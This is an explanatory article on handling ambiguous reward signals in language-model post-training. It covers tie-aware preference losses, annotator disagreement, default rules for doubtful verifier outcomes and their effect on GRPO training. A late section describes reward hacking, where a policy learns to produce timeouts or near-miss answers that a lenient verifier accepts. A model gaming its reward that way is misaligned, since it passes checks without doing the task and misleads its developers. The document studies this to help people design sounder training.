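# Handling ambiguous reward model judgements and training signals

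## What makes a training signal ambiguous?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make its answers more useful. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses.

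The scorer may be a reward model, a verifier or a judge. A reward model is a second model trained, usually on human comparisons, to give a response a numerical score. A verifier passes or fails a response, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running software tests. A judge is a language model that assesses responses.

A training signal is ambiguous when the available evidence does not settle the score. For example, two answers may be equally good, or a test run may time out. The algorithm still needs a number, so whoever builds the training pipeline has to decide what score to assign, and the policy learns from that score exactly as it learns from a well-founded one.

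### From a comparison to a score

An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model has to turn many such picks into a score for any single response. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in two steps. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the probability that A beats B be A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divide top and bottom by A's strength:

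P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that the annotator picks A is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

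To fit the scores, developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number, then minimise −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the dataset. The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher, and it shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows. The loss uses only two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", so an annotator who sees no difference must still pick one unless the designers add a label for ties.

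### Passes and fails

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifiable reward instead of a reward model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this reward in the usual way, as 1 if the finished response contains a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), sorts the tools that compute it into three types. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it is equivalent to a reference. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests or a proof through a proof checker. Model-based verifiers are language models that compare the response with a reference.

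For open-ended tasks, a judge can score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the prompt. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge gives a 0 or a 1 on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these marks, scaled so that a response with every desired feature and no undesired one gets 1. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a plain average, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. That fraction is the share of requirements met, not the judge's confidence. A rubric score can therefore look uncertain even when the judge gave a definite yes or no on every criterion.

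### How the score changes the policy

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three of eight responses pass. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.29 and each fail about −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation because, as Lambert explains, doing so gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

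Developers usually also hold the policy near the model from which training began. They do this with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the full objective becomes

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. A small β leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward.

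Neither formula accounts for how reliable the reward is, so a pass based on a guess changes the parameters by the same amount as a pass based on a thorough test suite.

### Five sources of doubt

Sometimes a training signal is ambiguous because two responses are about equally good. For example, two summaries of a news article might cover the same facts, but one opens with the date. Annotators may disagree about which is better, and the same annotator may choose differently at another time. Reading the summaries more closely would not help, because they don't differ meaningfully in quality.

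Annotators can also disagree because they have different, stable preferences. For example, one answer to a question about a mild fever might be two sentences long, while another includes a page of warnings. Half the annotators prefer the short answer, half prefer the warnings, and each would make the same choice again tomorrow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as aggregating such choices into a single scalar reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to the assumption that every choice reflects a score plus random noise. The pipeline therefore treats a lasting disagreement between two groups as if it were random variation in one person's choices.

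A reward model may have to score a response unlike its training data. A model trained on English conversations will still return a score for a contract clause in Welsh, and nothing in that score will show that the clause was unfamiliar.

Some checks, such as software tests, can find faults but cannot certify that a response has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a program that should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and step d, which is a + (n − 1)d, and a buggy twin that computes a + (n − 2)d. With a first term of 1, n = 5 and a step of 2, the correct program returns 9 and the twin returns 7, so that test exposes the bug. But when the step is 0, both programs return the first term, so a suite made up only of such tests would always pass the twin.

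Sometimes the check returns no verdict. The program under test hits a time limit, the response reaches its length limit before the final answer, or the judge writes something that the surrounding software cannot read. A pipeline may then assign a default result, as the training code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) did. A language model judged programs against test cases and had to reply with a structured record containing a true-or-false field. If the code could not read the reply, it tried to extract the record from the surrounding text, and if that also failed, it entered "false". If the request itself failed, the code returned a reward of 0. Formal proof attempts can also be inconclusive. *JURY-RL* (2026), which checks answers by trying to prove them, notes that one attempt can fail on a correct answer because the search ends before finding a proof.

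When a verdict is missing, it matters what caused the failure. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes training a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The judge gets the lowest reward for any attempt in which it uses up its budget without reaching a verdict or produces invalid output, so the penalty falls on the model that failed. But if a pipeline fails a program because the judge garbled its reply, it penalizes the policy for the judge's error. The fault is less clear when a response is cut off, since the policy may have rambled or the problem may have needed more room than the limit allowed.

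### Why one number is not enough

When a reward model gives two responses the same score, the Bradley-Terry probability that either is preferred is 50%. The annotators may have judged such pairs equal, or they may have split into two groups with opposite preferences. The training data may also have contained nothing relevant, in which case the tie is an accident of the model's parameters. The tie looks the same in all three cases, but each should be handled differently.

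The training loss produces this blending. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability for A equals q, so a 60/40 split drives the score difference towards log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model would learn the same difference if every annotator slightly preferred A and chose it six times in ten. A verifier's zero is also ambiguous, because it may result from a wrong answer, a slow server or an unreadable reply. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scalar reward model offers no principled notion of uncertainty and should be replaced by a distribution over possible rewards.

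Researchers divide the missing information into two kinds. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. For reward models, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) links aleatoric uncertainty to inconsistent labels and epistemic uncertainty to samples from outside the training distribution. Near-equal responses and lasting disagreement therefore produce aleatoric uncertainty, and the Welsh contract clause produces epistemic uncertainty.

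Incomplete checks and missing verdicts fit the scheme less neatly. Like epistemic doubt, they can be resolved, but this takes another test, a longer time limit or a second attempt, and more preference data would not help. Some apparent disagreement can also be resolved, for instance when annotators interpret vague instructions differently.

The distinction helps a developer decide where to collect more labels. A few hundred labels on Welsh contracts could make the reward model's scores there meaningful, whereas a few hundred more on the two news summaries would only confirm the tie. A developer cannot tell which situation applies from an ordinary reward model, because it gives only a single estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that this estimate neglects the epistemic uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. A model that predicts a variance along with the mean score captures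 the aleatoric part.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a bad response that receives a reward, and a false negative is a good response that does not. A buggy program that passes weak tests is a false positive. An answer checker that compares strings produces a false negative when the reference is "1/2" and the response ends in "0.5". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests for false negatives by rewriting reference answers in forms that are mathematically equivalent by construction, so any rejection must be the checker's mistake.

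Both terms assume that someone has decided what "good" means. A correct answer that the policy reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designers want sound reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi observe, but a success if they want only the right answer.

A default rule is a fixed instruction that designers set before training and apply to every doubtful case. The choice of rule determines which error the pipeline makes. If 70% of the doubtful responses are good, accepting them all produces 30% false positives, while rejecting them all produces 70% false negatives. Accepting them makes fewer errors, but choosing it for that reason assumes that both errors do equal harm and that the 70% figure will hold as the policy changes.

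### Six treatments

The table is based on a group of eight responses with three clear passes, four clear fails and one doubtful case. For simplicity, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Treatment | Reward for the doubtful response | Its advantage | Immediate effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | +0.50 | Becomes more likely, as a clear pass does |
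| Reject | 0 | −0.375 | Becomes less likely, as a clear fail does |
| Half credit | 0.5 | +0.06 | Barely moves here; rises if the other responses average below 0.5, falls if above |
| Leave out | None | None | No direct push; the other seven set the mean |
| Discount | Estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty, for example 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | −0.20 | Earns less than the estimate alone would give, and less still as doubt grows |
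| Send on | 1 or 0, from a better judge | +0.50 or −0.375 | Same as a pass or a fail, at the cost of a second check |

Reward model researchers call discounting "pessimism". The treatments also apply to comparisons in a reward model's training data, where leaving out means dropping the pair and half credit means setting the target probability to 50%. Pipelines differ even in how they handle a single source of doubt. Some penalise cut-off responses, while others mask them so that they do not affect the update.

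The choice also changes the advantages of the clear responses. A clear pass in this group has an advantage of +0.50 if the pipeline accepts the doubtful response and +0.625 if the pipeline rejects it.

The choice of how to score an ambiguous response matters most on prompts that the policy almost never solves. Suppose a group has seven clear fails and one response whose test run timed out, and the division by the standard deviation is restored. Under rejection, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Under acceptance, the timed-out response is the only one above the mean, and its advantage is about 2.6, twice what a clear pass earned in the earlier group with three passes. Half credit also gives 2.6, because halving the only non-zero reward halves both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation.

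## How should an annotator's doubt be recorded?

If a labelling form has only two buttons, the dataset records an unsure annotator's pick the same way as a confident one. A form with more options can record the doubt, but the developers then have to decide how to use it when training the reward model.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already gave annotators more than two options in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. To train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, they had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A contractor could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they could not be compared. When a contractor called the clips equally good, the researchers split the label evenly between the two clips. They left incomparable pairs out of the database. This kept a judgement that the clips were equally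 good separate from the absence of a judgement.

### One loss for several kinds of label

Write d for the score of response A minus the score of response B, and μ for the probability that the label assigns to "A is better". The loss that Christiano and colleagues used is

loss = −μ log σ(d) − (1 − μ) log σ(−d)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the annotator prefers A, μ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If the annotator calls the responses equal, μ is 0.5 and the loss becomes

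loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The slope of the general loss with respect to d is σ(d) − μ. Suppose A leads by 2, so σ(d) is 0.88. A half-and-half label gives a slope of +0.38, so training reduces the lead, while a label recording a win for A gives a slope of −0.12, so training extends it.

| How the dataset records the pair | What enters the loss | Gap at which the pair's loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
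| Forced choice | μ = 1 or 0 | None: a larger gap always lowers it |
| Dropped pair | Nothing | Any gap |
| Half-and-half label | μ = 0.5 | 0 |
| Soft label, 7 of 10 annotators prefer A | μ = 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tie as a separate category | The outcome "tie" | 0 |

Dropping a tied pair throws away information. The reward model will still score both responses, and nothing in the data will discourage it from scoring them 3 points apart, even though the annotator found them equal. When Christiano and colleagues replaced their contractors' labels with automatic ones based on the true game score, both clips often scored zero in games where points are rare. They report that these ties were informative as long as they were not too common. Frequency matters because if every label were a tie, a model could achieve the lowest possible loss by giving every response the same score.

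Forcing a choice on a true tie has the same average effect as a half-and-half label if annotators choose at random. Half of such pairs get μ = 1 and half get μ = 0, so the losses average out to the half-and-half formula. However, each pair still has an arbitrary winner, which a large reward model can memorise. Annotators may also break ties by habit. If they tend to pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to favour length, and more data will reinforce the error.

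Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers. They assumed a 10% chance that the contractor responds at random, which makes the predicted probability 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, where d is the difference between the two scores. This probability stays between 5% and 95%, so a single mistaken label can't add more than −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss, however large d is.

### Ties as a third outcome

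Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proposed giving ties their own probability. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that dates from 1967:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^−d)

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The parameter θ is at least 1 and controls how readily annotators call a tie. At θ = 1, ties never happen and the model reduces to the ordinary one. Two responses of equal quality tie with probability (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), which is one third at θ = 2 and two thirds at θ = 5. The loss for each pair is the negative log probability of the outcome the annotator reported.

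Now suppose that annotators behave this way but the form has no button for a tie, so they flip a coin. Response A then wins with probability P(A wins) + ½P(tie), and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model will fit that figure. Take θ = 5 and a true gap of 2. A wins outright 59.6% of the time and ties 37.7% of the time, so the coin flips bring its share to 78.5%. The score gap that corresponds to 78.5% is 1.30, about a third less than the true one. In general, the learned gap is

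learned gap = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d) ]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the forced choices weaken every preference but never reverse one. Liu and colleagues show that the distortion can't exceed log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.96 at θ = 5. Small preferences shrink by the largest proportion. At θ = 5, gaps close to zero shrink by 44%, while a gap of 10 shrinks by less than 10%.

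If every gap shrank by the same proportion, developers could compensate with a smaller KL penalty. The uneven shrinkage is harder to undo, because it changes how much the policy gains from a small improvement relative to a large one. It also makes the learned gaps inconsistent. For three responses with true scores of 0, 2 and 4, the formula gives gaps of 1.30 between neighbours and 3.08 between the extremes. No set of three scores fits all of these gaps, so a reward model trained on all three comparisons can only approximate them.

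An ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns the same weakened gaps from half-and-half labels as from coin flips, because the average loss is the same. Fixing this requires changing the probability formula. If annotators recorded ties, developers can fit the three-outcome model directly. If they didn't, Liu and colleagues solve the equation above for the true gap during training and subtract the estimated distortion, though this requires a guess at θ.

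The experiments give weaker support than the derivation. Most use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting held-out human choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decisive verdicts from one judge and 53.7% from another. Liu and colleagues lacked human data with a tie option, so they tested recorded ties using labels from language models. The three-outcome model's advantage grew with the share of tied pairs in the training set and was clearest when the set contained only ties, which is far from an ordinary dataset.

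### Annotators who disagree with each other

The tie model describes one person who sees no difference. When a group of annotators splits, a soft label records the split as a fraction μ. Training on each annotator's label separately has the same effect, since the individual losses add up to a multiple of the soft-label loss. A majority vote sets μ to 1 and discards the minority's labels.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets that had kept individual answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2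 diverged.

They then examined samples of these pairs by hand and found that most of the disagreement came from taste or interpretation. Annotators wanted different amounts of detail in 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. The prompt allowed several valid readings in about a fifth of cases. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The exact shares are uncertain because the categories overlap and the researchers agreed only moderately when assigning them. They also point out that the original public release of HelpSteer2, with 10,000 pairs, excluded pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it left out many contested pairs without choosing to.

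Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models' scores reflect such disagreement. They trained models with 8 billion parameters, some on majority labels and some on every annotator's label, and evaluated them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One model was trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores directly. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where the annotators agreed, and 1.34 on pairs where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. The model therefore scored strongly contested pairs more like agreed preferences than like ties.

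Training on every label made the models less confident, even on pairs where annotators agreed. For the Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, the average probability assigned to the higher-scoring response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed preferences and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. The gap between the two responses' scores still did not reveal which pairs were contested. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair is ranked as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models trained on all labels scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, while reward models that also predict a spread of opinion scored up to 0.648.

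This result need not conflict with the arithmetic of soft labels, in which a 60/40 split leads to a gap of only 0.41, because that figure applies to a pair whose split the model has fitted exactly. On a new pair, the model has to infer from the text alone that people would disagree, and a handful of labels per pair may be too little to learn this from. Recording disagreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to represent it.

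Collecting several human labels per pair is also expensive, so in *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model for ten judgements on each pair. They converted the votes into a margin m, which is 0 for a 5–5 split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The loss becomes −log σ(chosen score − rejected score − m), so a unanimous pair needs a wider score gap than an evenly split one to reach the same loss. With a 5–5 split, the loss still trains the reward model to score the human's original choice higher, so this is a milder change than a half-and-half label.

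In a test on 150 pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 prompts with more than one good answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The sample is small, and the results varied by dataset. On one dataset, the correlation fell from 0.677 to 0.637.

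Language models may also be poor substitutes for annotators who disagree. When Zhang and colleagues used one as a judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. Sampling ten verdicts from a model could reveal more doubt than asking for one, but only if its verdicts vary the way people's do.

### How ambiguous is existing data?

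*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested an open reward model on all 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, before and after it was trained on the dataset. The model agreed with the human choice on 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. On the other 26%, the trained model still preferred the response the annotator had rejected. On 8% of pairs, training had reversed a ranking that previously matched the human choice.

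Revel and colleagues suggest that ambiguous pairs are a major cause. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and on 73% of pairs these marks gave no reason to prefer either response. The reward model's two scores were also often nearly identical, and in many pairs the researchers could not tell the responses apart themselves. If random choices on ties explained the whole 26% disagreement, about half of the dataset would have to be ties, because a model would disagree with a coin flip half the time.

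However, the study does not prove this explanation. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as the annotator did both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the other way both times. Some human labels may therefore be plainly wrong, or the two models may share a bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Ten language models trained on HH-RLHF choices all stayed below an AUROC of 0.74, but adding features such as response length, toxicity and whether the response was a refusal raised the best result to 0.84. Some pairs that seemed ambiguous with a text-only model therefore contained a usable signal, although that signal may partly reflect annotators' habits.

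The estimated number of ties also depends heavily on the question asked. Liu and colleagues asked two language models directly whether the HH-RLHF responses were equally good. One marked 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties and the other marked 3,553, both below 3%. The yes-or-no marks in *SEAL* are much coarser, since two helpful answers of different quality get the same mark. Developers who want to know how much of their data is doubtful need to let annotators record their doubt as they label.

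### Postponing the decision, or capping confidence

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) recorded doubt as a separate label. Annotators marked each step in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. The neutral label let the researchers wait until they used the reward model to decide whether neutral steps should count as positive or negative. If the model gives a step a 50% chance of being positive, 40% neutral and 10% negative, the step is 90% likely to be acceptable when neutral counts as positive and 50% when it counts as negative. The model's user can compare both rules without collecting new labels.

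A middle label can measure usefulness instead of doubt. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a language model to sort reasoning steps into "good", "OK" and "bad". An "OK" step is correct and checkable but adds little, for example because it repeats earlier information. The model is instructed to label a step "bad" if verifying it would take extensive effort, so the dataset rejects hard-to-check steps by default.

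*Constitutional AI* (2022) limited the confidence of labels from a language model. The model compared two responses under a written principle, reasoned step by step, and then gave a probability for each. The paper clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60% because the trained policy otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. A target of 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, and a target of 99% to a gap of 4.6. The clamp protects against an overconfident labeller but erases the difference between a mild preference and an obvious one.

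### A comparison from chest radiography

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) directly compared default rules on the same medical imaging data. It collected 224,316 chest radiographs and used a rule-based program to extract labels from the radiologists' written reports. The program marked each finding as present, absent or uncertain. Uncertainty was common for some findings. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the program marked 12.8% of studies as uncertain and only 6.8% as present.

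The researchers trained image classifiers using five rules for uncertain labels: ignoring them, mapping them all to 0, mapping them all to 1, keeping them as a third class, and self-training. In self-training, a classifier first learned from the certain labels, and its predicted probabilities then replaced the uncertain ones. The table gives each rule's AUROC on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled independently.

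| Condition | Ignore | Map to 0 | Map to 1 | Self-training | Third class | Best significantly above worst? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 | Yes |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 | Yes |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 | No |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 | No |
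| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 | No |

Mapping uncertain labels to 1 was the best rule for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation, although the difference for consolidation could be due to chance. Irvin and colleagues attribute this pattern to what radiologists meant in their reports. A radiologist who wrote "possible atelectasis" usually thought atelectasis was likely, so treating the label as positive was close to the truth. Reports also often said that a shadow might be atelectasis or consolidation. The program then marked both as uncertain, but the reviewing panel often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. For cardiomegaly, many uncertain labels described borderline cases, such as a minimally enlarged heart, and a third class for uncertain labels preserved that information.

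The best treatment therefore depended on how the doubtful cases turned out when experts reviewed them, and this differed between findings in the same reports. Developers of preference data can run the same check by sending a sample of doubtful pairs from each category to a panel before they choose a rule. However, while a classifier has no influence over which radiographs it receives, a policy can learn to produce more of the responses that a rule favours, and the sample would then no longer be representative.

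## What does optimisation do to a fixed default?

To see how much the policy's influence over its own doubtful cases matters, we can start with a simpler situation where the pattern of doubt never changes. A short calculation then gives the best rule.

### When the pattern of doubt stays fixed

Suppose a scorer gives every clearly good response 1 and every clearly bad one 0, without mistakes. A share u1 of the good responses and a share u0 of the bad ones are doubtful, and the default rule gives all of them the same reward c, between 0 and 1. Good responses then average (1 − u1) + c·u1, and bad ones average c·u0. The difference is

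reward gap = 1 − u1 + c(u1 − u0)

The gap in average reward between good and bad responses is linear in c, the credit given to doubtful responses, so no middle value can beat both extremes. This is elementary algebra rather than a published result. Let u1 be the share of good responses that are doubtful and u0 the share of bad ones, and assume the rest are judged correctly. Accepting doubtful responses gives a gap of 1 − u0, rejecting them gives 1 − u1, and half credit gives the average of the two. If 30% of good responses and 10% of bad ones are doubtful, the gap is 0.9 under acceptance, 0.8 under half credit and 0.7 under rejection. If the percentages are swapped, the gap is 0.7 under acceptance and 0.9 under rejection.

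Whether it is better to accept or reject all doubtful responses depends on whether good or bad responses are more often doubtful, and counting errors can give a different answer. If 30% of good responses and 10% of bad ones are doubtful, as before, but only one response in ten is good, then 1,000 responses include 30 doubtful good ones and 90 doubtful bad ones. Rejecting them all makes 30 errors and accepting them all makes 90. Accepting them still gives the larger gap between good and bad responses, because the 30 errors affect 30% of the good responses, while the 90 affect only 10% of the bad ones.

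The formula covers only average rewards. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which half credit can reduce. If half of all responses are good and 40% of each kind are doubtful, the gap is 0.6 under every rule, but the standard deviation is 0.39 with half credit and 0.46 with full or no credit, so half credit gives the stronger signal after the division.

### Youden's J and the course of training

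If the default rule passes or fails every doubtful case, the reward gap equals the rate at which good responses pass minus the rate at which bad ones pass. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that passes bad responses more often than good ones. If the scorer gets the clear cases right, the default rule can't make J negative. But J will be zero if the rule rejects doubtful cases and every good response is doubtful, or if it accepts them and every bad response is doubtful.

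Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J shapes GRPO training. They sort the possible responses to a prompt into good and bad, and follow the probability p that the policy writes a bad one. On average, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / s) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The ratio J/s is the average advantage of good responses minus that of bad ones. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the policy learns from contrast, and there is little contrast when nearly all responses are of one kind. The second appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 moves little when the model's parameters change.

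All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. When J is above zero, bad responses die out, and noise affects only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. When J is zero, there is no systematic change, and when it is below zero, bad responses take over. If p starts at exactly 1, it stays there whatever J is, because training cannot reinforce a response that the policy never writes.

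They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped verdicts at rates they chose. Each run went through the problems twice, with no KL penalty. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

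| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results clearly show the change of direction around J = 0, but they give weaker support to the claim that noise changes only the speed. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave the long-run outcome open. The collapse at J = −0.1 may have a second cause. The training software gave a reward of zero to any response that ran past the length limit. Rad and colleagues suspect that this default added false negatives as the policy deteriorated, which would have lowered J further.

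The two runs at J = 0.3 resemble a strict default and a lenient one. The strict verifier, which rejected 70% of good programs, produced the better model, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false negatives are easier to tolerate than false positives. Their equation explains this only for prompts that the policy usually gets wrong. When passes are rare, s is small, and dividing by it amplifies each pass. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the equation predicts that the policy learns about 2.3 times as fast under the strict verifier as under the lenient one. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the lead shrinks to about 25%, because most groups under the strict verifier contain no passes. Once the policy solves more than half of its attempts, the equation predicts faster learning under the lenient verifier. (These comparisons come from putting the experiment's error rates into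 the equation, and Rad and colleagues don't report them.) The result is therefore evidence about hard problems and doesn't justify strictness in general.

With a KL penalty, training settles where the pull towards higher reward balances the pull back to the reference model. A lower J shifts that balance towards the reference model, so random noise leaves the policy permanently worse instead of only slowing training.

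### When the policy can produce doubt

The formula for the reward gap treats u1 and u0 as constants. This is reasonable for random errors, which are independent of the prompt and response once true quality is fixed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on features of the prompt and response. The rate of a systematic error can change during training, because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid it.

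Some timeouts happen because the test server occasionally stalls, which the program does not cause. Others happen because the program contains an endless loop. If timeouts are accepted by default, each endless loop earns the full reward, so the policy can learn to write them.

The KL-penalised objective makes it possible to calculate how far this can go. The policy that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to

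reference probability × e^(reward / β)

Rad and colleagues derive the same form for a single penalised update. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. A reward of 0.5 multiplies it by 148, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses are doubtful and in fact wrong. The table shows what share of the optimal policy's responses these would make up on two prompts. The reference model gives a clearly right answer 20% of the time on the first prompt and 0.1% of the time on the second, and all its remaining responses are clearly wrong. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

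| Reward for a doubtful response | Doubtful share, 20% clearly right | Doubtful share, 0.1% clearly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.0002% | 0.04% |

On the easier prompt, even acceptance does limited damage. On the harder one, it makes the optimal policy wrong about 91% of the time.

Acceptance multiplies the probabilities of doubtful and right responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. That ratio is 1 to 20 on the easier prompt and 10 to 1 on the harder one. Giving doubtful responses a lower reward c shrinks the ratio by a factor of e^((1 − c)/β). At β = 0.1, that factor is 148 for half credit and about 22,000 for rejection. A heavier KL penalty reduces this effect, and at β = 0.5 half credit shrinks the ratio by a factor of only 2.7.

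An error rate measured before training would not predict this. On the harder prompt, acceptance initially passes only about 1% of bad responses, so J is 0.99. Under the optimal policy, it passes 99.6% of bad responses, and J is below 0.01. A verifier that passed 1% of bad responses at random would have the same initial J, but its optimal policy would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 9% here.

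Results from real training can differ from these figures, because training usually stops before reaching the optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards. On the harder prompt, 99% of groups of eight would contain no clearly right response. In such a group, half credit gets the same advantage as full credit would, as in the earlier timed-out test example. Half credit may therefore protect less well than the 6% figure implies.

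Removing the KL penalty makes the outcome more extreme. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of response earn equal reward, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever kind was most common at the start. If the right answers are all of one kind and the doubtful wrong answers are all of another, accepting doubtful answers would eliminate them on the easier prompt and eliminate the right answers on the harder one.

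False positives can also rise quickly. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they were close enough to the correct number, and its false-positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50.

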